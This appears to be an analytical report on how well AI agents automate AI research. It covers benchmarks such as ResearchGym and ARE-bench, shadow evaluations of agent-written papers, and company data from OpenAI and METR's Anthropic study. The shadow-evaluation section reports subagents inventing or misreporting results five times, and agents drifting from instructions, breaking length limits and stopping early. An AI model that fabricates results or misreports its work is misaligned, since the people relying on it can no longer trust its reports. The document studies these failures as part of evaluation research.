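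Better scaffolds have also contributed to the gains. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench results by giving the agent's work more structure. One organises alternative sets of training data in a tree and keeps a shared memory of what worked. Another guides the agent through explicit stages for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. The system's designers chose those stages in advance, so the improved score partly reflects their knowledge of how to organise post-training.

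RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train models on records of agents attempting them. Such training may well make agents better at post-training, but it would also make PostTrainBench a weaker guide to how well they do other research.

### ResearchGym: finding a method that a paper's authors found

ResearchGym hides the methods of five published papers, which cover reinforcement learning, training models on a sequence of new tasks, searching across images and text, tokenizing materials-science text, and explaining time-series predictions. The papers have 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which test a method on a different dataset or in a different setting. An agent works on a single GPU for 12 to 24 hours with $10 to $20 of model use.

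In *ResearchGym*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the supplied baselines in only one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task counts as complete if the agent produces a valid result, even a poor one. The agent therefore produced no valid result on nearly three-quarters of the sub-tasks, so nobody could judge whether its method was good. To a large extent, the benchmark measured whether the agent could finish a set of experiments.

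The one success was on the task about explaining predictions, where the agent did better than the paper's published method. One success in 15 attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 30% for the success rate, and the true uncertainty is larger because the attempts cover only five tasks.

The agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours. *ResearchGym* attributes the agent's failures to impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak ideas, difficulty running several experiments at once and limits on how much text the model could process. Some of these are management problems that a better scaffold might reduce. Overconfidence in weak ideas is closer to a failure of research judgment, because an overconfident researcher would spend any extra time on the wrong experiments.

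ResearchGym also tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, and found a similar gap between occasional success and typical performance. Both models date from late 2025, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench. The ResearchGym results may therefore greatly understate what current models would do, although RE-Bench puts more weight on optimisation than ResearchGym does.

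### How much depends on feedback

Agents have done best where they can test an idea quickly and see exactly what is wrong. On AutoLab's attention task, Opus 4.6 completed a round of changes and measurements about every 55 seconds. A single training run in the invented data-filtering task takes ten hours, long enough for over 600 such rounds.

Speed alone does not explain the pattern, since Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.38 on the CUDA tasks even though a CUDA program usually runs in seconds. ResearchGym agents had a clear measure of success throughout, because they could call the grading program whenever they wanted. They could see from its scores that a method was worse than the baseline, but not why. A failed MirrorCode test is more informative because it shows the agent which command went wrong and what the correct output should have been.

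How long agents keep improving depends on the model and the task. Agents levelled off on ResearchGym and in METR's NanoGPT experiment, but on average they kept improving throughout Bespoke Labs' 24-hour tests. A plateau can mean that an agent has run out of ideas, is relying on misleading notes or has little improvement left to find, and the score looks the same in each case.

The effect of feedback is also hard to separate from the effect of familiarity. Ordinary programming provides detailed feedback and makes up much of the models' training data, while new research problems usually have neither advantage. Evaluators could test the effect of feedback by varying it within one task. On MirrorCode, they could give one group of agents the usual access to the original program, limit a second group to 100 uses of it, and tell a third group only how many tests it had passed. All three groups would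 rebuild the same program, so a large difference in their solve rates would come from the feedback.

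## What agents achieve on open-ended research questions

On an open-ended question, an agent has no score to raise and must decide for itself what to test and what would count as an answer. Agents have done much worse on such questions than on automatically scored tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the agents' results and rejected both.

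### Two questions and six days

The first question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Language models often show a stable pattern of behaviour, or persona. The researchers asked whether they could break a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether they affected a behaviour the agent had not trained directly.

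The second question, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off after a material drop in accuracy but not in response to harmless changes, without using the correct answers for the new data. The design also had to depend on a feature unique to this type of model.

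The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, its own computer and full internet access. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to subagents, which were other AI agents that it directed. One subagent acted as a referee and received only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

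Because agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too early, the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before they started writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. By the original five-day deadline, both agents had submitted drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject", along with plans for what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also repaired a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

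### Good engineering, rejected papers

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 out of 6** | **1 out of 6** |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "Reject" and 1 means "Strong Reject". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments hard to understand and thought the traits seemed hand-picked. Viet Nguyen objected that the TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that none could, which he called "a huge leap". He thought its one respectable result was an alarm that beat two existing methods on artificial data. The alarm scored 0.76 on that data but only 0.60 on real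 changes in the data, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The personas paper cited 16 works and had no figures in its main text, while the human researchers' paper on the same question cited 52 and had 15 figures.

The agents did all the engineering except for the one fault that the researchers repaired. They surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a later test on a second model seemed to overturn its conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented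 its results.

The agents did better than many of the researchers' collaborators had expected. In a survey before the experiments, nine of 11 predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The median forecast for a "Weak Accept" or better was 30%.

Both reviewers also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. For example, earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

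### Where the projects went wrong

The agents had reasonable ideas on the first day but had produced poor papers by the sixth. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why and identified five recurring failures. A two-hour task could have revealed some of these failures, at least in part.

The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They rejected hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, which were too weak to justify this, and presented the negative results as findings. They also put too much trust in favourable reviews. Both agents' final reports cited one outside service's recommendation to accept early drafts, although the other services and the agents' own referee were far more critical. A two-hour task could test this kind of judgment by giving an agent a small experiment and several conflicting reviews and asking whether the conclusion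 holds.

The agents responded to criticism uncreatively. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in another "Weak Reject". It narrowed its claims and added qualifications instead of designing a stronger experiment. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A short task that starts from a blank page would miss this failure, because the agents were good at proposing first ideas.

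The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never looked for another approach and wrote a paper about the negative result. A two-hour task is too short to show an agent persisting with a bad decision for four days, as this one did. The agent could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had no answer.

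Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learn from human data, and so do not realise they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Some agents also stopped early on AutoLab's 2- to 12-hour tasks, so evaluators can see part of this problem without a week-long run.

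The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after quick, mildly positive results from the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. One agent never used the paid review it had been given, and both agents broke the length limits. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift partly to compaction, which can lose an instruction. A two-hour run may be too short for compaction to happen even once.

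Evaluators could study some of these failures with less work by restarting saved runs. They could give several agents a copy of the TabPFN project as it stood after 14 hours and ask each to plan the remaining time. An expert could compare the plans in an afternoon. If the agents proposed good new approaches when asked, the original agent's problem was probably that it never stopped to reconsider. If they proposed only more checks of the negative result, they would seem to lack good ideas as well.

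### How much two papers can show

With no acceptances in two attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate runs from 0 to 66%. Even if each paper had the 30% chance that the collaborators forecast, both would have been rejected about half the time. The scores and logs are more informative than the acceptance count, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that the same failures appeared in both.

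Kirgis and colleagues accept that their findings might not extend to other research, such as incremental questions that need less creativity. They point out that the failures were consistent across all five runs, which include two pilots and a later repeat with another model. But all five runs used the same two questions, so they provide little evidence of how agents would do on others.

The standard was also much higher than in a task of one or two weeks, because the human teams had worked for months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they took only one question from each paper, that its authors had helped set the computing budget, and that neither agent used up its resources. The reviewers mostly criticised the choice of experiments and the reasoning, which more computing power would not have fixed.

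This is a good answer to the complaint that the agents had too little time, but without a junior-researcher baseline, the rejections cannot show whether the agents did worse than a beginner would have. A first-year doctoral student might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper on either question in two weeks. At the $12,000 per person assumed in the data-filtering example, two junior researchers on each question would cost $48,000 in labour. The authors could then grade the human and AI papers together without knowing which was which.

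Blind grading would also help address possible reviewer bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and had co-written the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and have released the reviews so that others can check. The agents' own AI referee also criticised the hand-picked traits and the unsupported conclusion about TabPFN. A bias against AI authors could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it would not explain why an experiment was missing or why a paper ran to a tenth page.

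Some members of the team that designed the study had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. They disclosed this and invited people with other expectations to take part. Those collaborators still disagree about what caused the failures. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

The agents ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. A fault in it forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN run 14 times and the personas run five times, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor despite the different numbers of resets. That comparison is weak, since the runs also addressed different questions. A stronger argument is that a similar set-up with the older Claude Opus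 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so the scaffold could support a long engineering project.

The researchers also repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent had the same time and money, but whenever it stopped early, the software sent it a new review and restarted it. It again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing novel. It misused its budget in the opposite way from the first agent, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its one clear improvement was to find and use a dataset with real changes in it, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

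The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. A better scaffold might still help, and Kirgis and colleagues put less effort into adapting Codex than OpenClaw. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw using logs from the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single incidents, much as the research agents had done with their experiments, and the changes did not seem to address the main problems.

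Stronger models may do better. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions without extended reasoning. It skimmed the literature and returned papers so poor that the researchers did not send them to the authors. Extended reasoning noticeably improved the work, but not enough. The researchers could not test Fable 5 as a research agent because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers.

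A related study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, covers the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised AI systems wrote full research papers, and experts compared each with a published original. The experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to favour the original method. But a published paper may be in a model's training data or easy to find online, which could help the AI systems. Using unpublished questions and outside experts would avoid both this advantage and the bias towards the original method, though the experts would know each question less well than the researchers who posed it.

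### When AI-written papers pass peer review

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues describe two successes from 2025. Sakana's system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers, which were submitted to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading language technology conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

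These results show that AI systems can sometimes produce work that reviewers consider good enough to accept when they are not told that an AI produced it. Bias against AI authors is therefore unlikely to have affected the decisions. The ACL result is more impressive than the workshop result because main proceedings usually have a higher standard, but people also contributed more to the ACL paper.

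One acceptance is weak evidence of reliability, especially if the developer may have made many attempts. One success in three attempts gives a 95% interval of 6% to 79% for the success rate. Sakana's result is easier to interpret than Intology's because the number of submissions is known, although that number excludes any drafts the developers discarded. A second committee might also have reached a different verdict, as sometimes happened in the NeurIPS experiments.

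Acceptance also does not establish that a finding is correct. A reviewer with a few hours may not discover that an experiment fails to support its conclusion, whereas Nguyen had spent months on the question he was grading. In the conference test, a system that picks its own topic can drop one that leads nowhere, but the agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer somebody else's question. Choosing a topic well is part of research, so the conference test still has value, but the freedom to choose helps explain how systems from 2025 could have papers accepted while a stronger model failed in 2026.

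### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR has tested research judgment with assignments smaller than a whole paper. In one task reported by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who would use such evaluations, scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is close to real research because a useful one has to measure something worth knowing and be practical to run.

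According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same summary quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on these tasks as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. It might be competent enough to pass as a colleague's proposal without being one METR would want to build. If so, models improved considerably in a year but had not yet produced anything METR would use.

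The result has some of the same weaknesses as the shadow evaluations. It depends on what staff at one organisation, METR, find useful, so a good design on a subject METR does not work on might score badly. It also lacks a human comparison. Most evaluations proposed by junior researchers might be useless to the same staff too.

The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people. Rating an argument takes far less time than a research project, so evaluators can collect many more results than from shadow evaluations. But rating arguments tests only whether a model can recognise good reasoning in someone else's writing.

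If models could reliably tell good research from bad, AI companies could use their judgments as rewards in training, as they already use automatic scores for programming. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of this ability in their results, because the AI referees were better at finding faults in the papers than the agents were at correcting them. The philosophy results are a reason to doubt it, although weak experiments may be easier for a model to spot than weak philosophical arguments.

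Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' poor results, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Evaluators could at least keep the designs and ratings from each round and have the same staff grade old and new work together, with dates and model names removed. Otherwise, a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could partly reflect a change in the graders' standards.

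## Whether benchmark results match research work inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures from its records of real work that its researchers had handed to agents. The agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The same month, METR published a study that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. These findings are compatible because agents can save researchers a lot of time without completing a project alone.

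### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

The tasks in OpenAI's records are requests that people in its research organisation make to coding agents during their normal work. The September figures relied on an AI classifier's verdicts and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also used "researcher" to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose the classifier cannot determine the outcome of a third of sessions and labels 46% of the rest successful. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Open-ended work probably has more unclear outcomes than routine work, so the published rates may be a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

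In the November update, OpenAI reports that unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

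| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

For August to October, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives figures for broader categories of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

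A week-long project usually needs several of these kinds of work. If success at each step were independent, an agent would build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it successfully only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that understands a project well enough to complete one step is more likely to complete the next.

### How a changing mix of tasks can bias the trend

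OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks all year. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to half, the combined success rate rises from 36% to 52%.

The bias can also run the other way, as in this invented example:

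| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Share of hard tasks | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall success** | **50%** | **45%** |

The agents improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate fell because staff trusted them with harder work. With March's mix of tasks, October's rate would have been 70%. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human does not solve the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

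OpenAI's September report contains signs of both effects. Between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and monitoring, where agents do well, which would inflate the trend. Staff also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would depress it. OpenAI could separate the two effects by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work and recalculating the overall rate with a fixed mix of work. Until then, the doubling on two- to four-hour tasks is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's staff, but weaker evidence of how much they improved at the same work.

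### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He starts from the horizons that benchmarks imply. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By that rule, newer models would have even longer horizons.

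His next premise is that the horizon on real tasks is only minutes long. From the companies' own charts, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which would make them about six and nine hours.

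Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He again blames evaluators' preference for tasks with a clear pass-or-fail result. He concludes that forecasts based on benchmark trends are wrong about both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving.

The best objection to the 33-fold gap is that the two sets of tasks measure human time differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses the times of people new to a project, whereas OpenAI's staff already know theirs. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, adjusting for that difference would shrink the gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that the difference in expertise could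 account for a factor of up to ten, but says that the remaining gap is still large.

By the same conversion, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider roughly two to eight hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% and 35% of tasks in that range, not far below the 50% expected of an agent with a one-week horizon. The 5- to 18-fold range is a rough guide, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the results.

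A researcher needs work that is fit to use, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell roughly sixfold when maintainers reviewed its work. Researchers may also give shorter instructions than a benchmark does. If a researcher types one sentence and adds details later, the session counts as assisted, even if the agent could have finished with fuller instructions. Naam's adjustment partly corrects for this, but its size depends on his assumptions about how many requests were unclear.

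**The choice of 80%.** As METR's test with Claude Opus 4.6 showed, failures on very short tasks can almost halve an 80% horizon. The premise that the gap is growing also depends on this choice. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes), gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
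|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly changes, much as Naam found, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the doubling time of 3.6 to 4 months reported for METR's tasks. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, especially at 16 minutes, which is far below either group. Extending the curve to longer tasks gives October's agents about a 13% chance of finishing a task that takes insiders 40 hours.

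If researchers delegate only the tasks they expect agents to complete, the records leave out many tasks that agents would fail. This supports Naam's case about agents' present level, since they would do even worse on a random sample of research work. But it weakens his case about growth, because the success rate can stay steady for months while agents improve if staff give better agents harder tasks.

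Naam is right to warn against applying benchmark horizons directly to a company's work. But differences in expertise and in the definition of success could explain most of the 33-fold gap, so the gap does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied research output rather than individual research tasks. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their access included benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and internal documents on autonomous research, according to passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi. They also held about 15 interviews.

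The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled by October 2026, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

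METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The scores also began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

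Staff estimates were far higher than the index's. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because METR's own research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

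Toby Ord reads the index differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores but repeats AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR relied mainly on evidence it could not publish. METR also reran its analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two.

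Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, which may mean that it was partly catching up. According to the iXBT article, an internal OpenAI version of the index shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

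Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public is left with METR's well-informed opinion and one visible set of scores that supports it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does receive access and free model use from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

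Those scores also come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to messier work. The study therefore shares a weakness with the benchmarks Naam criticises, but it does not depend on what any single agent can finish. On that question, METR's finding is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August, with people supervising. McCandlish summarises METR's view this way: AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

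### Faster research without autonomous projects

METR's earlier review also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. In the invented 60-hour task about lost accuracy, suppose an agent cuts the researcher's time on reproducing the drop from ten hours to two. It also runs the tests she proposes, cutting her search for the cause from 30 hours to 18, and writes most of the fix, cutting the last stage from 20 hours to five. She would finish in 25 hours, 2.4 times as fast. The same agent might fail every time it attempts the whole task alone because it picks the wrong explanation.

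The part that agents cannot do limits the gain. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If an agent makes half of a person's work ten times as fast, the person's work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast agent could only double the speed. A true 12-fold gain would require agents to take over at least 92% of the work. A company's progress also depends on computing power and on how quickly experiments finish, so Anthropic's employees could be several times as productive while its models improve only twice as fast.

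Kwa (2026) tried to use the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents increase research output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good and as necessary as before, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That is a strong assumption, because agents may write longer code or code that people would not have bothered to write. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

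An agent that usually fails can still save time if describing the task and checking the result are quick. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to describe a six-hour task and check the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 13%, she saves 17 minutes per task on average. At October's 35%, she saves 1 hour and 36 minutes, more than five times as much. If checking takes two and a half hours, she loses time at either rate. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

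Agents also let researchers try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing what worked. If each idea independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 40%. The researcher still has to supply the ideas and recognise the good result.

OpenAI's staff describe the same division of labour. According to the iXBT article, they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them, while some in pre-training had worked out solutions jointly with Codex. Staff also think they are better than agents at choosing promising directions, but one doubted that this would last.

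They still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, and METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too.

### ARE-bench: real sessions as repeatable tests

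Company records cover real work, but the tasks change every month and outsiders cannot rerun them. A benchmark can be rerun but usually leaves out a project's history. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by building tests from researchers' own sessions with agents.

The benchmark's 75 tasks come from sessions and project files collected from recruited researchers. Each task starts at the point in a session just before the original agent answered a request, with the files restored as they stood then, including outdated versions and failed attempts. The agent being tested gets the request, these files and a summary of earlier decisions that still apply. The summary draws on about ten previous requests on average.

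A hidden checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items covers what the researcher wanted and allows any valid method. Lin and colleagues find unstated requirements in the researcher's later complaints, but keep only those a competent researcher could have inferred at the time. The AI model GLM-5.3 applies the checklist, and a task counts as complete only if every item passes.

Over three runs per task, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56.9%. The other five models each completed less than 40%. GPT-6.1-Sol met 92.7% of the individual requirements, and 47 of its 76 failed runs missed only one or two requirements. Designing studies and running experiments were among the three hardest stages for every model. This is consistent with the low rate at which OpenAI's agents launch training runs.

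Much of the difficulty comes from a project's history. When Lin and colleagues checked only the requested deliverables and general professional standards, three models each completed about 69% of the tasks. Adding requirements from earlier decisions and project files cut this to 40%, 32% and 28%. Some drop was inevitable, because extra requirements can only lower such a strict score. But two of the models had scored within half a point of each other on the narrower check, and they ended almost 12 points apart.

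In one task, two runs got a broken training script working again. One passed all 20 items, but the other failed four because it had changed calculations that the project's reference paper required. A classifier that checked only whether training had resumed would count both as successes.

Each ARE-bench task is a single step, and the agent has between 30 minutes and six hours for 67 of the 75 tasks. Lin and colleagues also chose only requests of medium or high difficulty whose outcome they could check. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can continue somebody's project, but not whether they can run one for a week.

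An AI company could apply the method to a random sample of its own requests and give every new model the same sample, which would remove the bias caused by changes in the mix of requests. It could also have agents take over a longer project at several different points. In the invented data-filtering task, participant C needed 64 hours, or eight working days, to save 15% of the tokens. Evaluators could give an agent C's files from the end of day two, four or six and ask it to finish. If it reached the target from the day-six files but not from the day-two files, they would know roughly how much of the project a person still has to do before an agent can finish it.
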